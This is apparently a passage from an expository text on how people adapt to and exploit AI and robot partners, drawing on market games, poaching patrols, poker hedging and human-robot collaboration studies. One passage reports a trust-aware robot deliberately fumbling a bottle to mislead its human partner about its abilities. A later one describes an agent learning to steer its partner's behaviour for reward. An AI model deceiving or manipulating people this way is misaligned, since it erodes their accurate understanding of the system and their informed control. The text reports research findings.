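If both firms make 36 units, each earns 1,296 and neither can gain by changing alone.

One program always played a best response to the person's last move. If she had just made r units, it made (108 − r)/2. This amounts to planning with a simple human model, which predicts that she will repeat her last move. The prediction changes every round, but the rule behind it is fixed, and it leaves out her ability to choose a quantity for its effect on the program's next move.

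Suppose both firms are making 36 units each and she raises her quantity to 54. She earns only 972 in that round, which is 324 less than before. But the program responds by cutting its quantity to 27, and from then on she earns 1,458 a round while the program earns 729. She recovers her loss in two such rounds, and in every later round she earns 162 more than she did at the start. Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up some reward now to change what the other player does later.

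The other four programs learned in different ways. Fictitious play responded to the player's whole record, not just her last move. The trial-and-error program moved its quantity up or down by 4, kept going in that direction if its profit rose, and reversed if it fell. The reinforcement learner favored quantities that had earned it high profits. The imitator copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. In a pilot study people had guessed the rules too easily, so the researchers added some randomness. Players knew that the computer followed a fixed rule but not which one.

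The average quantities in the table come from the internet experiment. The profits come from a companion paper, *Incentives for Subjects in Internet Experiments* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2008), which estimates how much more or less 705 first-time players earned against each program than against the reinforcement learner. The estimates cover 40 rounds, so they are divided by 40 in the table to give profit per round.

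| Program | Units made by people | Units made by the program | People's profit per round, relative to the reinforcement learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to the last move | 52.0 | 27.8 | +257 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | +224 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | +89 |
| Reinforcement learner | 47.5 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Imitator | 46.4 | 48.4 | −557 |

First-time players on the internet earned about 1,007 per round on average. If the five groups were equally large, they earned roughly 1,260 against the best-response program, 1,230 against fictitious play, 1,090 against trial and error, 1,000 against the reinforcement learner and 450 against the imitator. People earned more than every program except the imitator.

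These averages include the rounds people spent finding out what the program did. People took the lead against the best-response program almost at once. They took longer to shift fictitious play, because it responds to the whole record of their past play, and a few rounds at 54 hardly change a long record.

High profits could also come from predicting the program well. To test this, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the program's next quantity and chose the best reply to it, but ignored how that choice would affect later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this player against the best-response program, the trial-and-error program and the reinforcement learner. Good prediction can't explain that, so they must have influenced what the programs did. Luck also helped against the reinforcement learner, which sometimes got stuck at very low quantities. The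 experienced players had chosen to come back, so they may have been keener than most.

One of them cycled through 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Making 108 units floods the market and loses him 108 points, but the best-response program then makes nothing in the next round, when he earns 2,660. He earns 1,890 and 1,638 in the two rounds after that, as the program gradually resumes production. His average is 1,520 points per round, which is more than the 1,458 he would get from always making 54 units and within 2 points of the best possible cycle. When asked how he had made his decisions, he wrote "tricked him".

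### What data from human pairs would have predicted

Dürsch and colleagues compared their players with those in a similar experiment where people ran both firms. People playing each other produced about 9% less than the quantity at which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. People playing the programs produced over 33% more than that quantity, or over 17% more in the laboratory, where the researchers paid them according to their profits. Two learning rules, best response and fictitious play, described people best when they played each other and worst when they played a program. A designer who chose a human model for its accuracy when people play each other would therefore have picked one of the least accurate models of how people play against a program.

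The researchers suggest that people may care less about being fair to a computer, fear its retaliation less, or think it is easier to fool. The comparison can't separate these reasons from the effect of the programs' behavior, because a program that backs down encourages aggressive play whether or not the player knows it is a program. The two experiments also differed somewhat in prices and length.

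The imitator shows that a simple rule can be hard to exploit. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price covers the cost, the firm that makes more units earns more. If a person makes 54 units to get the imitator to cut its output, it copies her, and both earn nothing. *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Dürsch, 2010) includes a proof that a player who knew the rule and the imitator's starting quantity would still average at most 46,374 points over the whole game, while the imitator earned 55,068. A player who cared only about beating the imitator could finish about 213 points ahead on average, while someone who always makes 54 units against a best-responding rival would finish 29,160 points ahead.

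This safety reduces profits for both players. Over the 40 rounds, profits fell for the imitator and for the people playing against it. When two imitators play each other, they tend to end up at 54 units each, where neither earns anything.

### Poachers who go back to what worked

The best-response program used only the person's last move. But *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied a defender that used a statistical model of its human opponents and refitted it after every round. Similar methods are used to plan patrols against poaching and illegal fishing.

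In their game, people recruited online play poachers who set a snare in one of 25 areas of a wildlife park. Nine rangers guard one area each. Players see how much each area is worth, how likely a ranger is to be there, and what they lose if one is, but not which areas the rangers will guard. Each group played five rounds over an average of 2.3 weeks, and about 38 people per group stayed to the end.

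In the first round, the researchers used patrols that minimize the harm from the worst possible attack, which requires no model of the attackers. After each round, they fitted a model to the attacks so far, computed the best patrols against it, and invited the same people back. In all the models, a poacher gives each area a score, a weighted sum of features such as its animals and risk, and chooses an area with a probability proportional to exp(score). Each model had its own group of players, and another group faced the worst-case patrols throughout.

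| Model behind the patrols | Round 2 | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One set of weights for everyone | Worse than worst-case patrols | Better than them from round 3 in one park layout and from round 4 in another |
| Separate weights for each attack | Worse | The worst results overall |
| Separate weights, planning for the most harmful set | Worse | Better in rounds 4 and 5 in one layout |
| SHARP, which includes past successes | Slightly better | The best in every round |

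The early losses were large. In one layout, the defender's score in round 2 was −5.26 with the single set of weights and −0.18 with the worst-case patrols. In the other layout, the model with the single set of weights needed all five rounds to make up its losses, and the other two older models never did. A real round of patrols can last months, so the animals might be gone before the model became useful.

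Part of the problem is induced shift. The first map shows only a few levels of protection, so the fitted model has to extrapolate how poachers react to other levels, and the planner then chooses patrols that look good because of those extrapolations. More data of the same kind would not fix this, as Kar and colleagues point out, because any extra players in round 1 would have seen the same map.

The players acting as poachers also changed their behavior from round to round. After a successful attack, they chose a similar target in the next round 75% of the time, compared with 52% after a failed one. The older models accounted for which areas people attacked but not whether the attacks succeeded, so they could not predict this difference.

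SHARP takes into account how past attacks turned out. For each type of target, it subtracts the number of failed attacks from the number of successful ones, divides by the total, and averages the result over the rounds so far to get an attractiveness A between −1 and 1. It multiplies the weights on animals and penalty by 1 + dA, and the weights on ranger probability and distance by 1 − dA. If poachers have always succeeded at a type of target, the animals there count for more and the risk for less. The factor d sets how much the past record counts, and rises from ¼ after the first round to 1 after the fourth. For targets nobody has seen yet, SHARP uses the success rates of the five most similar ones.

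In an example from the paper, every attack on a certain kind of target succeeded in round 1. An older model gives that target a score of −0.29, and SHARP gives it 0.855. The predicted probability of an attack is proportional to exp(score), so relative to a target whose score is the same in both models, an attack there is about three times as likely under SHARP as under the older model.

Kar and colleagues also tested a version of SHARP with full trust in the record from the start. It beat the model with a single set of weights but did significantly worse than SHARP with gradual trust. So modeling the poachers' experience seems to help, as does caution when there is little data. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of modeling experience, because even the version with full trust uses borrowed success rates for unseen targets.

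SHARP is a fixed model in one sense, since its rule for how success changes behavior never changes. It also pools everyone's results, so it can't distinguish between a poacher who got caught and one who got away. SHARP may be adequate for people who go back to what worked, but it would be less suitable for someone like the player with the four-step cycle, who changed his behavior to change the program's.

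### A hedge from poker

The worst-case patrols did better than most of the model-based patrols at first, but later fell behind some of them. A designer might want a compromise between planning for the worst case and relying on a model. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a way to get one, called the restricted Nash response, and tests it on two-player Texas Hold'em poker.

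The idea is to plan for an altered game in which a hidden coin decides what kind of opponent the AI faces. With probability p, the opponent follows the model. Otherwise the opponent is free to play whatever is best for them. The AI can't see the coin, so it needs one policy for both cases. In a zero-sum game, the solution is the policy π that maximizes

p × V(π, c) + (1 − p) × (lowest V(π, h) over all opponents h)

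where c is the model of the opponent. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives the minimax policy. For any p in between, no other policy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model, because such a policy would also have a higher total.

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out by hand. The clone from earlier plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

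| Weight p on the model | AI's policy | Average against the model | Average in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The policy in the middle row keeps two thirds of the possible gain and takes on one third of the possible loss.

The hedge doesn't require a theory of how people adapt, because the worst case covers every possible response. The defender using the third model in the poaching game also planned for a harmful case, but considered only sets of weights fitted to the limited data on attacks so far, and still lost heavily in round 2.

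### When people know their choices train an AI

Hedging limits the damage from a wrong model, but people can also influence what the model learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who only wants money should therefore accept any positive offer.

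The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game. In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to WashU, the researchers' university. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also described people giving up money to teach an AI fairness.

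People who act differently while being recorded can distort a clone enough to reverse the AI's plan. Suppose an AI has 10 dollars to split, and people would normally accept an offer of 2 dollars 70% of the time and an offer of 5 dollars always. The AI earns 5.60 dollars on average by offering 2 and 5 dollars by offering 5, so it should offer 2. But if people who know they are being recorded accept the low offer only 40% of the time, a clone trained on those recordings will lead the AI to expect only 3.20 dollars from offering 2, so it will offer 5. The clone is then wrong about ordinary behavior, and the people who distorted it get the higher offer they wanted.

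If a designer assumes that recordings show ordinary behavior, this change causes model error before anyone has met the AI. Collecting more recordings in the same way would repeat the error. But the change outlasted the training in these experiments, so the recordings may be a better guide to the same people's later behavior than they first appear. Someone who dries dishes in front of a robot's cameras might also be more careful than usual, and might or might not stay that careful afterward.

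### Cooperative machines

People can also take advantage of a program's willingness to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate earns 0.6 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. With a human partner, guilt or a sense of fairness may outweigh the extra 0.4.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people show the same restraint toward machines. In nine experiments, people played with either a human or an AI. According to the NOMIS Foundation's summary, the experiments used four classic social-dilemma games and a new game about returning favors. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less, though only when that served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI.

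People behaved differently because they knew their partner was a machine. Distrust can't explain the difference, since they expected the same of both kinds of partner. Nor did it come from people gradually discovering a program's weakness, as in the market game. A clone trained on human pairs would miss this difference from the first encounter, however well it predicted how people treat one another.

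The effect also varies by country. In a later study by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans in two such games, while participants in Japan treated both about the same. A correction for exploitation estimated in one country could therefore make the model worse in another.

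### From the laboratory to the road

Driverless cars are the obvious place to look for this behavior, because other road users meet them repeatedly and can gain from their caution. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on both studies, warns in the LMU Munich press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets autonomous cars into traffic, they will cause their own jams at the side of the road.

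A simple calculation shows why a pedestrian might treat such a car differently. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to her, waiting is worth 0, and stepping in front of a car that fails to stop is worth -100. She gains by crossing only if she is more than about 99% sure that the car will stop. She therefore waits if human drivers stop 95% of the time, but crosses if she learns that a driverless car stops 99.9% of the time. A car that relied on recordings of pedestrians and human drivers would wrongly predict that she will wait, which is an example of the Lucas critique.

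The warning is still an inference from games played for small stakes, with no collisions, police or other drivers. Someone who would exploit a program for a few extra points may be unwilling to risk injury by relying on a car to brake. People may also keep their distance from a car whose behavior they don't yet understand.

Observations on the road could show whether people adapt, but only if they track behavior over time. If more pedestrians step in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers in a given month, that may reflect how people see machines in general, as in Karpus and colleagues' experiments, or which streets the cars use. If, at the same crossings, pedestrians step in front of driverless cars more often as the cars become familiar, and the rate doesn't rise for human drivers, adaptation is the more likely explanation.

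Even that would not show that a fixed human model had caused the trouble. A car may stop for everyone because its designers gave it a strict safety rule, in which case even a perfect model of how pedestrians adapt would not change what it does. To show that the human model was the cause, one would need evidence that the car predicted the pedestrian would wait, and that it would have driven differently, perhaps by slowing earlier or choosing another street, if it had predicted she would cross.

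The same care is needed when an operator makes its cars more assertive. The operator may be reacting to people exploiting the cars, or the cars may have been too timid from the start. Pedestrians also have to learn the new policy, so retraining on recordings made while they are learning it could start a cycle like the one at the narrow door.

### How much carries over to teams

People in the market game experimented, worked out a rule nobody had explained to them, and accepted a loss to change what the program did next. There is no reason to think they lose these abilities when they share a goal with a machine. In the Overcooked study, people seem to have used similar skills to keep out of a rigid partner's way.

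Being easy to influence is a weakness with a rival but often an advantage with a teammate. The program that plays a best response to the person's last move was very easy to exploit in the market, but the same trait can help in the game with three letters. If the pair is stuck on C, the person can switch to A, and the program will follow after one mismatch. An agent could lead a person who copies its last move in the same way. The person can't lead an agent trained against the random clone, because that agent never leaves C.

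The hedge used in poker also has a different effect in a team. At the narrow door, a robot that goes with probability ⅓ earns 0.33 whatever the person does. When p is below 5/6, the restricted Nash formula selects this policy instead of always going, which protects the robot from earning 0 if she starts going half the time. But the policy gives up the reward of 1 that the pair would get if she learned to wait, and she has no reason to learn because nothing she does affects the result. Making adaptation pointless is attractive in a zero-sum game, where an opponent's adaptation can only hurt the AI, but in a team it removes the chance of reaching a convention.

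Few real teams share every interest, though. Two people who both want clean dishes may each prefer that the other scrub the pans. If a robot scrubs whatever its human partner leaves in the sink, she may start leaving it the worst pans, for much the same reason that people made about 52 units on average against a program that backed down. The dishes still get done, so a reward that counts only clean dishes would not be affected until the robot became the bottleneck. Whether her new habit is a problem depends on what the reward leaves out, such as her time, the robot's time, or how she would feel about doing the same to a person.

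## Robots with an explicit model of how a person adapts

Designers can give a robot a reason to lead by having it plan with an explicit rule for how people change. If the rule predicts that a person will adopt a better way of doing the task, the robot can accept a lower reward until she does. Stefanos Nikolaidis and his collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University ran many of the early experiments with this approach, using short household tasks.

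### Modes, memory and adaptability

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the bounded-memory adaptation model. In its main example, a person and a robot have to turn a table before carrying it out of a room. The robot's sensors point forward, so the job goes better if the robot ends up facing the door. A person who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way, and if the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

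A mode is a way of doing the task that specifies what both partners do, such as turning the table clockwise. The person follows one mode at a time. She remembers only the last k steps, and takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps. If it differs from her own, she switches to the robot's mode with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. The researchers call α her adaptability, which ranges from 0 (she never switches) to 1 (she always switches at once). The model also includes a small chance of a random action.

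In the three-letter game, for example, a robot that is stuck on C with a person can switch to A and wait for her to follow. Over 20 rounds, switching does better on average than staying on C if her α is above about 0.06.

A robot doesn't know a new person's α, but it can learn about it from how she handles disagreement. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and start by treating them as equally likely. After each disagreement, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by the probability of her response given that value, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If we leave out random actions, the first few updates look like this:

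| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance that she switches at the next disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Kept her mode once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Kept her mode twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Switched once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 75% |

The robot plans with α as a hidden part of the state, alongside parts it can observe, such as the angle of the table. Its policy maximizes the expected return over the whole task, so it takes into account that a disagreement takes time but also reveals something about α. In the table task, the robot always began by turning the table its own way, and switched to the person's way once it was confident that the person wouldn't switch.

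In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set the memory length, k, to 1, which proved too short. Sometimes the person and the robot switched modes at the same moment. When the person then went back to her original mode, the robot had just been following that mode, so it mistook her stubbornness for adaptation. This happened in 23% of the samples, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Setting k to 3 let the robot interpret such cases correctly. A much longer memory would make the planning problem far larger and the robot slower to notice a change.

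Nikolaidis and colleagues then tested the robot online with 69 people, who chose their moves by clicking buttons and saw the results on video. All of them initially preferred the worse way of turning the table. With the new robot, 57% switched to the better way. A second robot learned each person's preference by swapping roles with them and then followed it, and only 26% of its partners switched (p = .036). A third robot always insisted on the better way, so its partners had to adapt to finish the task. They rated it less trustworthy than the new robot's partners rated theirs (p = .048), though the two groups were about equally satisfied.

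### Sharing control of a robot arm

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues applied the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). Such arms can help people who have limited use of their own arms. In the experiment, the robot arm had to clear two bottles from a table, and the order mattered.

Here the robot can't be sure which mode the person is in. She may overshoot with the joystick, and a push straight ahead fits either bottle. The robot therefore assigns a probability b(α, m) to every combination of an adaptability α and a mode m. After each joystick input, it computes

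new b(α, m′) ∝ P(input | m′) × Σₘ P(m′ | m, α, robot's action) × b(α, m)

The sum gives the probability that she is now in mode m′, allowing for the chance that the robot's last action made her switch. The factor before it measures how well that mode explains the input. Suppose the robot is sure that she wants the left bottle, moves right, and then sees her push the joystick to the right. The robot's average estimate of α would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 if her inputs always matched her intentions, but it rises only to 0.70 if they match 90% of the time, because the push may have been a slip.

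The joystick moves the arm only if the robot acts on its input, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the person and go for the better bottle. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted 0.32 points for each step in which the robot appeared to pursue a different bottle from the person's. Reaching the better bottle was worth 11 points and reaching the other was worth 10. The penalty for three steps of disagreement was therefore slightly less than the one point the robot could gain by continuing toward the better bottle, and the penalty for four steps was more.

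In the experiment, 51 participants each did the task three times. The researchers asked each person which bottle she wanted to take first, then defined the other one as better. This stood in for cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't, for example that one bottle is too heavy. One group worked with the adaptive robot, one with a robot that always went for the better bottle, and one with a robot that worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped her get it.

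With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered toward the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the helpful robot, 15 of 17 steered toward their original choice every time. The adaptive robot's teams therefore scored significantly higher than the helpful robot's (p = .001) and significantly lower than the insistent robot's, which got the maximum score by design. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the insistent one (p = .010) and gave it an average of 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the adaptive and helpful robots did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

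The trust result has another weakness, because some of the lost trust may have come from surprise. The researchers told people in the adaptive and helpful groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not describe giving this warning to the group with the insistent robot, which ignored its users the most.

The researchers built the helpful robot by setting α to 0, which makes it the closest thing in this experiment to a robot with a fixed human model. But they also made the two bottles equally valuable to it, so it would have had no reason to lead people toward either one even if its model had included adaptation. The comparison shows that people can be led to a better choice, but it doesn't show how much modeling adaptation helps.

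The robot's behavior was also sensitive to the size of the penalty. In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) simulated the same task with other values. With a penalty below 0.32, the robot always ignored the person, and with one of 0.45 or more, it nearly always gave in, whatever her α. The penalty stands in for the trust the robot might lose by disagreeing, which nobody had measured on this scale, so even an accurate model of adaptation doesn't settle how hard a robot should push.

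### A robot that fails first

People also adapt without copying the robot. Someone who sees a robot drop heavy plates may start handing it lighter ones. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of adaptation and tests it with a robot arm.

The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot can put two bottles in a red one. The team's reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round. The robot has two weaknesses that the person doesn't know about. When it reaches for the closest bottle, it may hit a green bin and knock the blue bin, with the cups in it, off the table. The robot also can't lift the other bottle while that bottle is full of water. The person can prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle.

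| | Person only clears cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot reaches for the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot reaches for both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears cups, whatever the robot does. Each time she sees the result of a robot action, she has probability α of learning that action's row of the table, if she hasn't already. Once she learns a row, she gives the best reply to that action from then on, but she learns nothing about the other rows. If she sees the blue bin fall, for example, she may move it next time, but she still has no reason to empty the bottle. The researchers set α to 0.9 and had each team play three rounds.

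The paper doesn't compare this approach with a fixed human model, but its payoffs allow the comparison. A robot that assumes the person will only ever clear cups does best by staying idle, and earns 6 over three rounds. A robot that reaches for both bottles every time earns nothing in the first round. By the second, the person has learned with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. By the third, the person has had two chances to learn, so the probability is 0.99 and the expected reward is 3.96. The expected total is 7.56.

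| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reach for the closest bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Reach for both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Reach for the closest bottle, then twice for both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Reaching for both bottles is worth 12α − 4α² over the three rounds, which exceeds the 6 from staying idle only if α is above about 0.63. If the person learns more slowly, the robot should stay idle, as it would under the fixed model. With more rounds, the robot has more time to make up for the early failure. Over ten rounds, a robot that always reaches for both bottles does better than an idle one if α is above about 0.17.

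The plan in the last row comes from a robot that assumes complete adaptation, meaning that after seeing any one action the person learns the whole table with probability 0.9. This robot starts with the closest bottle because failing there lowers the total less, and it predicts a total of 8.56. But if the person learns one row at a time, she isn't ready when the robot reaches for both bottles in the second round, and the team's expected total is only 4.6, which is less than with a robot that assumes she never learns.

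In the experiment, 60 people each worked with either the row-by-row robot or the complete-adaptation robot. When the robot had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned, teams with the row-by-row robot earned 42% more on average than teams with the complete-adaptation robot. The difference was 52% when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time and passed the answer on to the robot. The overall effect of the learning model was statistically significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < .001).

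People's behavior mostly fitted the row-by-row model. Of ten people who had seen the complete-adaptation robot reach for the closest bottle, six did not empty the other one in the second round. Two of the four who did said only that there had been enough time. Three of the eleven people with the row-by-row robot emptied the bottle in the first round, also because there was time, so teams with that robot did better in that round than the forecast of 0. In the second round, 73% of the people with that robot gave the best reply, compared with the 90% assumed in the model, and by the third round everyone had learned.

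With an α of 0.73, reaching for both bottles is worth about 6.6, only slightly more than the 6 an idle robot earns. The 73% comes from eight of eleven people, a sample too small to rule out a true rate below 0.63. The right α also depends on who is learning. The participants came from a university campus, and the experimenter told them that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and explained what that meant. People without that hint might take longer to work out that the water was the problem.

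One model of learning worked better than another in the experiment, but no robot planned with a fixed human model, so the results don't show that modeling learning beats ignoring it. An idle robot would have been a simple and demanding comparison, since it earns 2 points every round without risk.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also proved that if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, then once she knows the best reply to at least one of its actions, it should stick to the best action she knows how to answer until the end. Trying something new lowers reward now in order to raise it later, so if it is worth doing at all, it is worth more in an earlier round. This result makes the best policy quick to compute. Being able to tell whether she has learned also lets the robot limit its losses. When α is above 0.5, a robot that reaches for both bottles once, and goes back to staying idle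 if she hasn't learned, does better than one that always stays idle.

### When the model of learning is wrong

A rule for how people learn is still fixed, and it can be wrong like any other model of human behavior. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) measured in simulation how much harm a wrong rule does. The task resembles a row of four slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for a machine, and the robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees whether it pays out, so the robot has to infer from her requests which machines pay out more often.

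The researchers trained one robot for each of five ways a person might learn. They trained a sixth for a person who does not learn, because she already knows which machine is best and usually asks for it. They then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered the average number of payouts, compared with the person playing alone.

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robots with a wrong model of learning | Robot that assumes no learning |
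| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually asks for the machine with the best record | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payout, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each machine as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Favors machines that could still turn out well | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

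In 16 of the 20 mismatched pairs, a wrong model of learning did better than assuming no learning. But in 11 of the 20, the person would have been better off with no help. Four of those 11 involve the near-perfect learner, whom even the correct model couldn't help. The robot trained for people who usually ask for the machine with the best record was fairly safe to use even when its model was wrong, since it helped every kind of learner except the near-perfect one. So a designer who is unsure how people learn might do better with a model that works tolerably for many kinds of learner than with the most plausible model.

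Chan and colleagues also proved that ignoring a person's learning can do permanent damage. Suppose a robot always plays the machine the person has requested most often, and she always requests the one with the best record so far. A good machine that pays nothing on its first few tries may never get another chance, because her requests and the robot's choices reinforce each other. The three-letter pair stuck on C has a similar problem.

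The slot-machine players were all programs. An experiment with real people showed a different flaw in the bounded-memory model, which treats α as constant throughout a task. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa had 43 people carry the table in two parts, and reset the robot's estimates in between. They expected people who got their way to trust the robot more and then be more willing to follow it. These people did trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched to its way in the second part.

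In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to follow the robot in the first task, 79% refused again in the second. Several said they expected the robot to give in because it had done so before. Of those who had followed the robot in the first task, only half followed it in the second.

These people were responding to the robot's policy, which the model doesn't account for. When a robot gives in to stubborn people, they learn that being stubborn works. The robot's low estimate of their α may then predict their behavior well, even though they might have followed a robot that had never given in. Similarly, players learned to exploit the market program that backed down. Writing a rule for adaptation into the plan therefore doesn't remove response shift, because people can also change how readily they adapt.

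### Estimating the rule during play

A natural reply to this objection is that the numbers in the rule don't have to be fixed in advance. The bounded-memory robot already estimates each person's α as it works with her, and designers can let it estimate more. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) lets the table-carrying robot speak and adds a second number, compliance, for the probability that a person follows a spoken command. When the robot could say things like "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone who started with the worse way switched, compared with 60% when it could only act. When the robot instead said that it thought it knew the best way to do the task, this did not help in the same way, because many people doubted the claim.

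A robot can also track how a person's trust changes during a task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models trust as a hidden quantity on a scale from 1 to 7. It shifts after every success or failure, by amounts the researchers estimated from 222 people's ratings. The robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and the person can step in and take any object herself. The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle. With the glass, the team earns 3 points if the robot moves it safely, loses 9 if the robot breaks it, and gets 0 if the person steps in, so she should let the robot try only if she thinks it will succeed more than 75% of the time.

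The trust-aware robot therefore moved the bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that her trust was high enough. A comparison robot tried to move the glass first, and people with little initial trust stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people stepped in significantly less often with the trust-aware robot. However, the comparison robot ignored trust and also chose actions only for their immediate reward, so planning ahead may partly explain the difference.

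The same model sometimes led the robot to fail on purpose. If it was likely to break the glass and the person trusted it too much, it would fumble a bottle so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. The fumble misled her about the robot's skill with bottles, which gave her a more accurate idea of its chances with the glass. The shared reward counted the saved glass but not what she might think if she found out the robot had fumbled on purpose.

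If people change in ways the rule doesn't describe, the robot can at least give more weight to recent evidence. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) does this for a person and a robot that control a machine together. Its model of the person specifies how many steps deep she reasons about what the robot will do. The robot keeps a probability for each depth and updates these probabilities as they interact, using a forgetting factor to discount older observations. With a factor of 0.9, for example, an observation from ten time steps ago would count about a third as much as a new one. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation so far.

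Estimating numbers during play can correct a wrong value of α, but not a rule with the wrong form. In the pilot study with a one-step memory, the robot updated its estimate after every move and still ended up with high confidence that stubborn people were adaptable. In the hallway, it would estimate a low α for people who held out because it had given in before. To tell them apart from people who never change, the robot would need a rule in which a person's willingness to adapt depends on the robot's past behavior. Its designers would have to think of that rule themselves or learn it from data.

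## Learning from data how a person changes

Designers can train a neural network to predict a person's next change from earlier encounters, instead of writing down a rule for how people adapt. The network can pick up patterns its designers never thought of, but only if the data include examples of people changing.

### Predicting the next strategy

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driverless car that brakes before roadworks so that the cars behind it slow down too. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver behind may overtake it the next time they meet. The car therefore has to predict how its behavior will change what the driver does in later encounters.

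Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that a partner keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may switch to another before the next. The strategy is latent, meaning the agent can't observe it directly. The agent represents it with eight numbers, written z.

After each encounter, an encoder network takes the agent's record of the situations, its own actions and its rewards, and computes z, a prediction of the partner's strategy in the next encounter. A second network, the decoder, uses z and the agent's actions in that next encounter to predict the results and rewards. The training data doesn't include the partner's strategy, but the decoder can predict well only if z contains the relevant facts about the partner, so the encoder learns to include them. At the narrow door, for example, z would have to indicate whether the person will go or wait.

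The agent's policy takes z as an input. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rᵢ is the reward from encounter i and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Because later encounters count, the agent can gain by ending one encounter in a way that leads the partner to a more convenient strategy in the next. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also trained a version that maximizes only the reward of the current encounter and so has no reason to influence anyone.

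In one simulation, the agent has to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moves a little clockwise if the agent ended the last encounter inside the circle, and counterclockwise if it ended outside. The version without influence learns to reach the target accurately wherever the target moves. The full version learns to stop short or overshoot, which keeps the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, and it gets more reward.

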